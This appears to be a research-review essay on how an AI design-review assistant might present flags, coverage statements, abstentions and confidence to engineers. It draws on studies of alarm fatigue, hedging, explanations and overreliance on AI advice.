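An assistant that says "checked" should also say what it checked for, because a model that looks for one kind of problem may not report another. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology cases in which a patient had a lung nodule and also a life-threatening condition, such as air trapped around a lung. Four models reported the dangerous condition almost every time when the instructions asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of cases when the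 instructions asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. In a smaller test of three flagship models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always left it out, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it at least 83% of the time.

In another test of 24 cases, a second model checked each narrow report for important omissions and recovered every omitted condition. On 24 other cases with nothing to find, it raised three false alerts. Shin worked alone and used AI models to mark the responses, and the newest models may do better. Still, a design assistant told to compare fire ratings could pass over an undersized electrical feed on the same sheet. A second, open-ended pass might catch it but also raise some false flags.

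An assistant should therefore provide a coverage statement with its flags, listing what it checked, which problems it looked for and what it did not check. For the worked package, the statement could look like this.

| Result | Items | Details | Action for the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | See list | Judge each flag |
| Checked, no defect found | 870 | Dimension chains, callout targets and specification values only. In tests, about 7 in 1,000 such items were defective | Search according to what a miss would cost |
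| Could not tell | 50 | Sheet A-214: scan too coarse to read | Check against the original file |
| Not checked | Not counted | Structural calculations; Addendum 2 (file missing); whether the design meets the owner's needs | Review as if there were no assistant |

The assistant could truthfully report 95% coverage here, but that percentage counts only the kinds of item it can check. The 1,000 items exclude the calculations and the missing addendum, so the figure would be the same if ten addenda were missing. The last row therefore matters more than the percentage.

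If the team has not measured how often "checked, no defect found" is wrong at the current review stage, the assistant should include in that statement that the error rate is unknown.

### What people do when the AI abstains

Some systems decide whether to abstain by comparing the AI with the person who would take over, an approach called learning to defer. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used a simple version to find animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The AI gave each photograph a score between 0 (no animal) and 1 (animal), and deferred to a person if the score fell between two thresholds. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds to find the highest combined accuracy at an acceptable rate of deferral.

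With the pair they chose, the AI deferred on about 1% of the photographs. It was right on 97.8% of those it kept and would have been right on only 57.7% of those it deferred. Volunteers would need about three hours a month for the deferred photographs, instead of 302 hours for the full set.

A design firm would need a record of how well its engineers judge the same items, which few firms have. An engineer may also be no better than the assistant at reading a smudged dimension, in which case the item should go to whoever holds the original file. Basing the thresholds on past human answers also assumes that people judge a deferred item as they would without AI.

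Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption with 198 people, each of whom judged 80 deferred photographs. For each photograph, participants saw a notice that the AI had deferred, the AI's tentative answer, both or neither.

People were right 58.4% of the time with neither the notice nor a tentative answer, and 61.9% with only the notice. The researchers suggest that the notice made people concentrate harder because they expected a difficult image. Tentative answers lowered accuracy overall. Without the notice, a correct tentative answer raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7, partly because people and the AI tended to struggle with the same photographs.

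The researchers chose photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half, but its real accuracy on deferred photographs was 57.7%. At that accuracy, the same effects would still produce a small loss of about 0.7 points.

In a design review, the assistant abstains on some items and gives results on others. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to this. It asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Every clinician treated three patients without AI, then six with it. For those six, one group saw the AI's prediction for every cause. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. The table covers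 only the predictions that the system withheld or would have withheld.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed necessary treatments more often than they did without AI. This happened even though each clinician had confirmed in advance that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a deferral to mean that the condition was absent. Alternatively, the conditions that the AI did show may have come to mind more easily.

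Either could happen to an engineer who sees 80 flags on other sheets and a single line about sheet A-214. The ranges are wide, though, at 22–42% for missed treatments without AI and 31–53% when predictions were withheld. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the difference.

Experience with such a tool may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used one in practice and by 2 points among those who had. But the study was too small to compare the groups properly, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians.

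The two experiments' results may differ because each photograph appeared alone, so the notice drew attention to it, while the clinicians had other predictions to look at. This favours a notice that names a specific action, such as opening the original of sheet A-214, although neither experiment tested such wording.

Both experiments also support hiding the tentative verdict, as does research on how people express doubt. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI answers were much less willing to say they did not know, even when accuracy earned them money. The advice nearly doubled their confidence. An engineer who would have written "cannot verify from this scan" might accept the assistant's guess instead. The assistant can still explain why it abstained, for example by saying "the second digit is illegible", without giving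 a verdict.

### How often current models guess

An assistant can report what it could not judge only if the underlying model admits it. Vendors can train for this, but leading models differ enormously. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models with factual questions from fields such as law, health and engineering, and calculates a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

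The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it does not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The model that guesses least also gives fewer right answers, so it isn't necessarily the best choice. We can estimate the number of right and wrong answers per 100 questions from the published scores. The last two columns subtract either 1 or 9 points for each wrong answer.

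| | Right | Wrong | Score at 1 point per error | Score at 9 points per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 48 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 54 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 46 | 29 |

Carbon gives 10 more right answers than Argon and between two and three more wrong ones, so it is the better choice unless an error does about four times as much harm as a right answer does good. Opus 5.5 gives the most right answers but ranks last by a wide margin if errors do a lot of harm.

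These rates don't transfer directly to drawings because the questions test recall, while a design assistant is given the documents. The rates also depend on the choice of questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (September 2026) reports a rate of 15% for Argon on an earlier version of the test. A firm can measure the behaviour it cares about by blurring 50 dimensions or removing 50 datasheets and counting how often the assistant still gives a verdict.

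The same test should include legible items, because an assistant that abstains too readily also costs money. Suppose the team hides the linework flags in the worked package, which is the safer default if they prove unreliable, and lists all 500 linework items as "not checked". The 40 flags would have led the engineer to 4 of the 10 linework defects for $1,000 of checking. Checking the other 460 items costs $11,500. Catching all six remaining defects would save $12,000, barely more than that checking costs, and catching 60% of them would save $7,200.

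## Wording and displaying confidence

A floor plan gives an overall dimension of 5,700 mm, but the two dimensions that should add up to it, 2,300 mm and 3,200 mm, total 5,500 mm. The scan is smudged, and the first dimension may be 2,500 mm, in which case nothing is wrong. Suppose the assistant grades the worked package's 80 flags as before, with 18 of the 20 "likely" flags and 14 of the 60 "possible" ones real, and grades this flag "possible". It could show the flag in four forms.

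| Form | What the engineer reads |
|---|---|
| Bare alert | Dimensions do not add up |
| Graded flag | Possible defect: dimensions do not add up |
| Number | 23% chance of a defect: dimensions do not add up |
| Phrase with highlighting | I'm not sure I read this correctly, but the dimensions do not add up (with the 3 in 2,300 highlighted) |

In every form, a separate line gives the severity: "If real, the wall will be 200 mm out of place." A single label such as "medium priority" would hide that this defect is fairly unlikely but expensive. A missed defect costs $2,000 and a check costs $25, so a flag with a 23% chance of being real is well worth checking. Whether the engineer checks it depends partly on the form.

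### Why people ignore alarms

When an alarm is often false, people respond to it more slowly or stop responding. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect. It tends to appear when the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, is below 50%, as Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk explain in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014).

People differ in how they react to a given PPV. Some roughly match it, answering about half of the alarms if half are real, while others answer nearly all or nearly none. In an experiment by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, the share of people who answered nearly every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as the PPV rose from 50% to 90%. Considerably more people ignored nearly all alarms when the PPV was below 40%.

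The number of alarms also matters. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 care providers using default alarm settings on medical devices with 15 using settings adapted to the patient. The second group had fewer alarms and answered a larger share of them.

The worked package's flags have a PPV of 40%, so some engineers would probably start to skip them. The linework flags, with a PPV of 10%, are the most likely to be skipped.

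### Graded alarms in the laboratory

When alarms are graded, people can respond to the strong ones and skip the weak ones. Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether they do, using 44 students in a simulated control room at a chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals while an automatic system checked about six containers a minute and raised an alert when it detected a possible bad one. They had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container and could not inspect it. They lost as many points for a needless repair as for ignoring a bad container. Before the main run, they practised with feedback and learned the true PPV of each kind of alert.

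Of every 100 containers, 30 were bad and 68 triggered an alert. One group saw all 68 as identical red alarms. The other two groups saw the same number of alerts, divided into two or three levels of strength.

| Version | Alert | PPV | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strength | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two strengths | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three strengths | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
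| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two strengths than with one, and fewest with three. They improved by making fewer needless repairs. The number of bad containers they missed did not fall significantly.

The response counts help explain this. Students could not tell real alerts from false ones of the same strength, so the counts imply about 22 needless repairs with one strength, 10 with two and 9 with three. They also imply that students left about 13, 12 and 9 bad containers, respectively, unrepaired despite an alert. Grading the alerts shifted students' attention to the strong ones, but in the two-strength version, half of the bad containers that triggered an alert triggered a yellow one, and students ignored most of those.

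Ignoring the warnings was sensible in the experiment because both errors cost the same, so a repair was worthwhile only if the container was more likely bad than good. For an engineer, however, missing a $2,000 defect costs 80 times as much as a $25 check, so ignoring a 23% flag, as the students ignored a 29% warning, would be an expensive mistake.

Suppose engineers checked the worked package's flags at the same rates as the students. With 80 identical flags, they would check about 45 and find 18 of the 32 flagged defects. With graded flags, they would check all 20 "likely" ones and about 14 of the 60 "possible" ones, and find 21 of the defects. Grading would therefore lead to 11 fewer checks and three more defects found, but 11 flagged defects would remain in the design. A team that introduces graded flags has to make clear that "possible" flags also need to be checked.

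### A stricter alarm can lead to fewer misses

When alerts came in three strengths, students answered most of the red and amber ones and almost none of the yellow ones. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the students were treating the graded system as a simple alarm with a stricter threshold. *Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) tested this with 60 students and the same kind of task. The researchers added a simple alarm that sounded only for cases strong enough to be red or amber, which gave it a PPV of 69%.

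On its own, the strict alarm missed about 7 of the 30 bad containers, and the lenient alarm missed about one. Yet students who used the strict alarm missed fewer than any other group, probably because people answer most alarms they can trust. Someone who answered every strict alarm would miss only those 7, while the response counts from 2014 imply about 14 misses with the lenient alarm. Only the strict alarm and the three-strength version improved students' ability to tell good containers from bad, compared with the lenient alarm.

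Zirk and colleagues recommend strict alarms for people doing several tasks at once, with the three-strength version as a compromise where designers want the alarm itself to miss less. This is the best experimental support for showing engineers fewer flags, but it applies only if they would otherwise skip many of them. If a team checks every flag, hiding the weak ones only makes it miss defects.

### What changes when people can look for themselves

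Grading seems to help less when people can verify an alarm. The students in the control room could not, but an engineer can open the drawing. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) let people look up whether an alarm was valid and raised the cost of each lookup. They expected grading to become useful as the cost rose, because it could save some lookups, but it brought no benefit over plain alarms.

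Student pilots did no better with graded alerts either. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports two experiments with 12 student pilots each. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target while watching a traffic display for conflicts, meaning aircraft that would pass within three miles. An imperfect alert warned them of conflicts, sometimes with an extra "maybe" level for borderline cases. The extra level did not make pilots more accurate overall in either experiment. In the first, they steered the cursor about 7% less accurately with it. In the second, it made them worse at detecting conflicts when the steering was difficult.

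The second experiment also used a more lenient threshold, with 16 false alerts and 4 misses instead of 10 of each. The pilots' d′ rose from 1.9 to 3.4, which Wickens and Colcombe could only partly explain. The rise seems to contradict the result for strict alarms, but about 70% of the lenient alerts were still real, and the pilots could see the traffic for themselves. Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming the same benefit when the PPV is below 50%, as it is for the worked package.

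A small study of baggage screening suggests that the value of graded advice depends on the tool's reliability. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (2026), people searched X-ray images with either a plain "danger" or "safe" verdict or advice in four grades. With plain verdicts, their sensitivity rose steadily as the tool's reliability went from 70% to 90%. With graded advice, their sensitivity rose until reliability reached 80%, then fell. The analysis included only 18 people, six at each level of reliability, so a few unusual participants could have caused the drop.

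None of these tasks involved hours of searching through documents, so they don't test the most obvious use of grades in design review, deciding what to check first. An engineer who starts with the 20 "likely" flags finds 18 defects in the first 20 checks, while one who checks the flags in random order finds about 8.

### Words and numbers

"Possible" is a poor name for the lower grade. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which people used or understood it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a synthesis of 20 studies on 52 probability expressions, which found that different groups of people broadly agreed on the meanings of most of them, with "possible" the notable exception.

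How people interpret a probability phrase also depends on context. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* notes that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare, and that the severity of the event affects how people use and understand such phrases. An engineer might therefore read "probably a defect" as a different probability for an undersized feed to a fire pump than for a misnumbered detail, even if the assistant meant the same percentage in both cases. Stating the severity on its own line may not prevent this entirely, but putting a number beside the phrase makes it less likely.

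*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) cites research showing that people tend to find words more natural, while numbers are more precise and less ambiguous. But a precise number from a language model can still be wrong. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to choose a number on a scale. The software should therefore base both the word and the number on the assistant's record of real and false flags, rather than let the model choose them.

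Even an accurate percentage can mislead if the reader doesn't know what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight chatbot users answers with confidence labels and asked what the labels meant. Some understood a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was correct, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to check it again. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

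Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with one of six displays:

- no indicator
- a "high" or "low" confidence label
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of the sources
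- the icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

People rated answers marked as high-confidence only slightly more accurate than those marked as low-confidence (3.77 versus 3.62 on a five-point scale). No way of stating confidence affected these ratings significantly more than another. People trusted the chatbot slightly more with plain labels than with percentages, although most of the people interviewed had said they preferred percentages. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the choice of display no longer mattered. Trust fell most after the chatbot gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

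This experiment measured impressions of a single screenshot, not decisions, and an engineer who works with an assistant for months has time to learn what its labels mean. The results still give little reason to expect that replacing a label with a percentage will change behaviour by itself. Explaining what the number means is more useful. For example, "In tests, 14 of 60 flags like this one were real" makes it clear that nobody has checked this flag yet.

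### "I'm not sure, but..."

A hedge, a phrase that expresses doubt about a particular statement, can work very well if it appears in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI tries to pick it from 24 similar ones. The AI had picked the wrong piece in 64% of the moves they used. They asked 210 people to judge each move as if they were giving the instructions, and varied what the AI wrote about it.

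| What people saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and hedges where the AI was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the puzzle board itself | 65% | 30% |

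With the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped a good deal, even without mentioning doubt, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. For the smudged dimension, a precise description would be "2,300 + 3,200 = 5,500, but the overall dimension reads 5,700" instead of "dimensions do not add up".

Hedges on wrong moves reduced their acceptance further, but placing those hedges required knowing the right answers, which no real assistant does. When hedges were placed according to the AI's own uncertainty, 69% fell on wrong moves, which is hardly better than random placement because 64% of all the moves were wrong. Acceptance of correct moves dropped from 87% to 49% when they carried such a hedge. The AI was GPT-4.1, which newer models have long overtaken, and hedges would be more useful from a model that estimated its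 uncertainty more accurately. Before adding hedges, a team should check that hedged flags turn out false more often than unhedged ones.

The choice of pronoun may also matter. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which some AI answers began with "I'm not sure, but...". *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that this wording made people rely less on wrong answers and that an impersonal version was less effective. According to Poelitz and colleagues, the hedges in the same experiment lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. In both accounts, hedges made people more cautious, but it is less clear that they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. An engineer who is more cautious about the assistant could dismiss a real defect that it flags, so "I'm not sure" should come with an instruction, such as to open the original file.

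### Highlighting the doubtful part

Highlighting can mark the specific digit that is uncertain, whereas a hedge applies to the whole flag. Villavicencio and colleagues compared levels of detail in displaying uncertainty with 192 people, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of an AI that was right on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a single bar for the whole answer, and the third saw a diagram with a number for each step of the reasoning. For the fourth, the software coloured individual words a darker red the lower the probability the model had assigned them.

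People who saw coloured words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no uncertainty. The researchers found no sign that the increase was limited to correct answers. The bar and the diagram did not affect agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also checked less, opening the AI's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without it, and searching the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram seemed clear enough to replace outside checks. None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%.

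The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail, because each display used its own graphics and the coloured words took their confidence from a different source than the other two displays. The figures also came from GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, and such models are often overconfident. But the drop in checking is a concern for design review. A tidy diagram of how sure the assistant is about each step could discourage an engineer from opening the drawing, where the evidence is.

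Highlighting has worked better in programming. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which software highlighted the parts of AI-written code that a programmer was likely to edit. Programmers finished faster with the highlights and preferred having them. These highlights predicted where someone would need to make a change, while the coloured words in the medical study marked where the model was uncertain about its wording. A model can be uncertain how to phrase a correct fact, and it can also write a wrong number with high confidence. Warren and colleagues also mention a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers.

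For drawings, this is a reason to highlight places where the engineer can settle a doubt, such as a smudged digit, an unfamiliar symbol or a callout with two possible targets. The assistant can find some of these by reading the same part of the drawing several times and comparing the results. This measures doubt about the drawing more directly than the probability of each word in the assistant's comment does.

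### The engineer's own confidence

An AI's stated confidence can also change how sure people are of themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict incomes from personal profiles. Each person made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI that stated its confidence, and 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 80%. People working alone were right 64% of the time.

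Participants' confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, and stayed closer to it afterwards. Their accuracy did not change. During the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence made them more overconfident. At first, more accurate participants were slightly more confident, but this link disappeared once the AI had been involved. Telling participants after each prediction whether it was right weakened the shift towards the AI's confidence, and with this feedback the effect was no longer significant in the last stage.

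*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people felt more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, though only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

Engineers rarely get such feedback, so little would correct the drift. After reviewing flags marked "90%" all morning, an engineer may also feel surer about the unflagged items, even though the assistant's figure does not measure the engineer's own chance of spotting a defect. This extrapolates from income predictions, but it is a reason to avoid a prominent confidence score for the whole package.

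### Telling engineers the overall error rate

A team can also tell engineers in advance how often the assistant is wrong. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this with 70 people who looked for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. An automatic system marked suspected mines. Its stricter setting missed 22% of the mines and flagged 12% of the images without one, while its more lenient setting missed 10% and flagged 24%. The researchers told half of the participants which setting was in use and what it meant.

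Informed participants trusted the system more and were about equally ready to report a mine under both settings. Uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the system produced more false alarms. But knowing the rate did not make anyone better at telling mines from other objects. Telling engineers the overall rate prevents false expectations, but they also need information about each flag to judge it.

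A false-alarm rate is also easy to misunderstand. Participants were told in the script to expect false alarms on 24% of trials, but the system produced false alarms on 24% of the images without mines, which was 12% of all images. Its PPV under this setting was 79%. In the worked package, the assistant flags 5% of the sound items, but its PPV is 40% because defects are much rarer than the mines were. An engineer who heard only the two false-alarm rates would think the design assistant's flags were more trustworthy than the mine-detection system's.

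People do not easily make this conversion themselves, even if they work with such tools. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) asked 28 radiologists to estimate the chance of breast cancer from its base rate, the share of cancers that a hypothetical detection tool finds, the tool's false-alarm rate and its verdict on an X-ray they could not see. On average, their estimates were 30 percentage points too high, and the base rate had no significant influence on them. When a tool that finds every cancer had found none, the chance of cancer was zero, but the radiologists still gave higher figures. Presenting the numbers both as fractions and in the friendlier form "5 in 1,000" did not solve the problem.

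The team should therefore do the calculation and give engineers the result. For the worked package, the result would read "In tests at this review stage, 70% of text flags and 10% of linework flags were real, and about 9 in 1,000 unflagged items were defective." The wording includes the review stage because the PPV changes between stages.

### Choosing a form for the smudged dimension

A bare alert suits flags with a high positive predictive value (PPV), meaning flags that are usually correct. People in the control room answered most of the strict alarms, and grading the alarms added nothing when people could check whether an alarm was valid. A bare alert does not suit the smudged dimension, because an engineer who has met several false flags of this kind may skip it.

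The argument for grading flags comes from the 2014 experiment, in which people with graded alarms wasted less effort. But they also readily dismissed the weaker alarms, so the smudged dimension's grade should only decide its place in the queue, after the 20 "likely" flags. "Check the original" would be a better name for its group than "possible", because the engineer would know what to do.

The research on probability words supports using a number. The radiologists' errors suggest giving engineers the chance that a flag is real instead of the rates used to calculate it. Judging by the chatbot experiment, giving the number is unlikely to change much by itself.

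The puzzle experiment supports describing things precisely and hedging the exact point of doubt, if that doubt is a good sign of error. The doubt probably is a good sign here, because the engineer can see the smudge too.

These forms can be combined, although there seems to be no experiment on such a combination with design reviewers. The flag could read:

> **Needs checking against the original file: sheet A-105, overall width**
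> 2,300 + 3,200 = 5,500, but the overall dimension reads 5,700. The highlighted 3 in 2,300 is smudged and may be a 5.
> **Likelihood:** in tests, 14 of 60 flags in this group were real errors.
> **Severity:** if real, the wall will be 200 mm out of place.

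## Explaining a flag so that an engineer can check it

The flag for the smudged dimension gives the engineer the sum and the doubtful digit, so checking it takes one look at the original file. An assistant could instead write a paragraph explaining why the dimensions look wrong. Some explanations help people find an AI's mistakes, while others mainly make its advice more convincing.

### Explanations that only persuade

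*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations with 1,626 people on three tasks. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, 84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that had most influenced the AI or a phrase that an expert found convincing. For the LSAT, an expert wrote one or two sentences supporting the answer.

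Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% with highlighted words as well. Explanations from experts did no better.

On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects cancelled out in the averages. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%, possibly because most people could already spot those mistakes on their own.

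Many earlier studies found that explanations help, but in nearly all of those that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the AI was much better at the task than the people. In one, people alone identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. With an AI that good, anything that makes people agree with it more often raises their accuracy. A vendor who reports that explanations made engineers more accurate should therefore also report how engineers did on the false flags.

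### The cost-of-checking argument

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations can do better than this. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person who receives advice from an AI can accept it unchecked, check it, or do the task alone.
2. Accepting it takes almost no effort but risks an error. The other two options take effort.
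3. People weigh the effort against the benefit of being right, often without noticing that they do so.
4. An explanation therefore reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking sufficiently cheaper. If following the explanation is as much work as doing the task, people who would have accepted the advice unchecked will still do so.

In the worked package, 10% of "likely" flags are false. If changing a sound item costs $300, accepting one of these flags unchecked costs $30 on average. Checking it might take 24 minutes if the engineer has to search the standard and the drawing. At $100 an hour that costs $40, so accepting the flag is cheaper. If the flag gives the clause and the location, checking might take six minutes, or $10, and is worth doing. A page of reasoning that takes 24 minutes to follow would still make checking more expensive than accepting. In practice the engineer may weigh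 these costs differently, because the firm pays the $300 but the engineer has to meet the deadline.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The main explanation was a line drawn on the maze from the start to the exit it suggested. If the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

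| What the researchers changed | Acceptance of wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| Added the line in small and medium mazes | No clear change |
| Added the line in large mazes | Fell |
| Wrote the path out in words ("left, up, right...") instead | No lower than with the suggestion alone |
| Coloured the line blue after it crossed a wall | 0% in a group of 15 people |
| Paid 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer | Fell |

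In the last study, participants could give up some of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up more for the line in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for the line than for the written path. This also fits the argument, since they paid most for the explanations that saved them the most work.

The researchers suggest that Bansal's team found no benefit because the reviews were too easy to judge without help and the LSAT explanations were too hard to follow. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Another difference seems at least as important. The line in the maze is a complete argument for the answer, so if the answer is wrong, the line has to cross a wall somewhere, while highlighted words in a review don't prove the answer right or wrong.

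An engineer can settle some flags on drawings by adding up a chain of dimensions, but no highlight can prove that a note is ambiguous. The additional brackets that Nandy and colleagues showed as examples had no detectable effect, and they did not reduce the work of checking the suggestion.

### Newer tests of the argument

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared written explanations on a visual task and a verbal one. In one experiment, 100 people solved puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. In another, 80 people answered LSAT questions. In both, the AI was right on six out of ten questions.

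On the visual puzzles, no kind of explanation helped people significantly more than the AI's answer alone. People who saw a written explanation corrected 16% of the AI's errors, the lowest share of any group, although the differences between groups could have been due to chance. In a smaller experiment with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding an explanation made people more confident but not more accurate (49%).

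Explanations by ChatGPT-5 raised people's accuracy on LSAT questions from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. People accepted 89% of the AI's correct answers, up from 63%. They also corrected 48% of its wrong answers, up from 28%, but still missed more than half.

The argument about the effort of checking can explain the difference between the tasks. A reader can compare a written reason directly with a written question, but has to translate a description of a picture back into shapes, as with the written path through the maze. The argument doesn't explain why people given short expert explanations from Bansal's study were only 55.5% accurate on the same LSAT questions. Each group had only 20 people, so the result needs repeating. For drawings, it supports marking the evidence on the sheet instead of describing where it is.

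An assistant could also explain why it is unsure instead of why it raised the flag. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of explanation in a study of 208 people who checked eight factual claims. The AI judged each claim true or false and was right about half of them. One group read an explanation of the verdict. Another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which pointed out where the evidence agreed or conflicted. A third group saw only the verdict and a percentage. Everyone could click to open the two documents behind the verdict, and then either used the verdict or asked for more research.

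| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| People who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Explaining the uncertainty was no better than explaining the verdict, and some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory. Both kinds of explanation reduced the number of people who opened all the evidence. This did no measurable harm in the study, perhaps because the explanations quoted the relevant passages, but skipping evidence would be risky with an assistant that misquotes a standard.

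All but three of the 208 people opened at least one document. In earlier studies where the evidence was behind links to other websites, people clicked on it only 10–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues think the difference is partly because the documents were in the same window. An assistant should therefore show the relevant piece of the drawing and the text of the clause inside the flag. However, these participants could ask for more research without having to wait for it or do it themselves, while an engineer would have to do one or the other.

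### What happens when people can check an alarm

Alarm researchers have measured both the benefit of giving people the data behind an alarm, which they call alarm validity information, and the time it takes. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. In the first, the students could not check whether an alarm was real. Of the 35 students whose alarms were real at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms.

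In the second experiment, students could open an image of the container, which always showed whether an alarm was real. They now rarely ignored alarms. Even when only 10% of the alarms were real, students checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. When 90% of the alarms were real, they were right only 87% of the time, because they obeyed many alarms without checking.

Checking an alarm took about eight seconds, during which the students could not work on their other task, calculating orders for chemicals. Students in the groups whose alarms were real at most half of the time got about 61 orders right, compared with 75 in the first experiment. They gave up about a fifth of their other work to check alarms that were mostly false.

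In the third experiment, nearly doubling the time per check to 14 seconds made students check only slightly less often. This fits only loosely with the argument that people check less when checking takes more effort, which would predict a larger drop. Perhaps 14 seconds still seemed short. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave students an additional task instead, and those for whom only 10% of alarms were real went back to ignoring most of them. An engineer with four packages due on Friday is in a similar position, and may skip flags even when each one contains good evidence.

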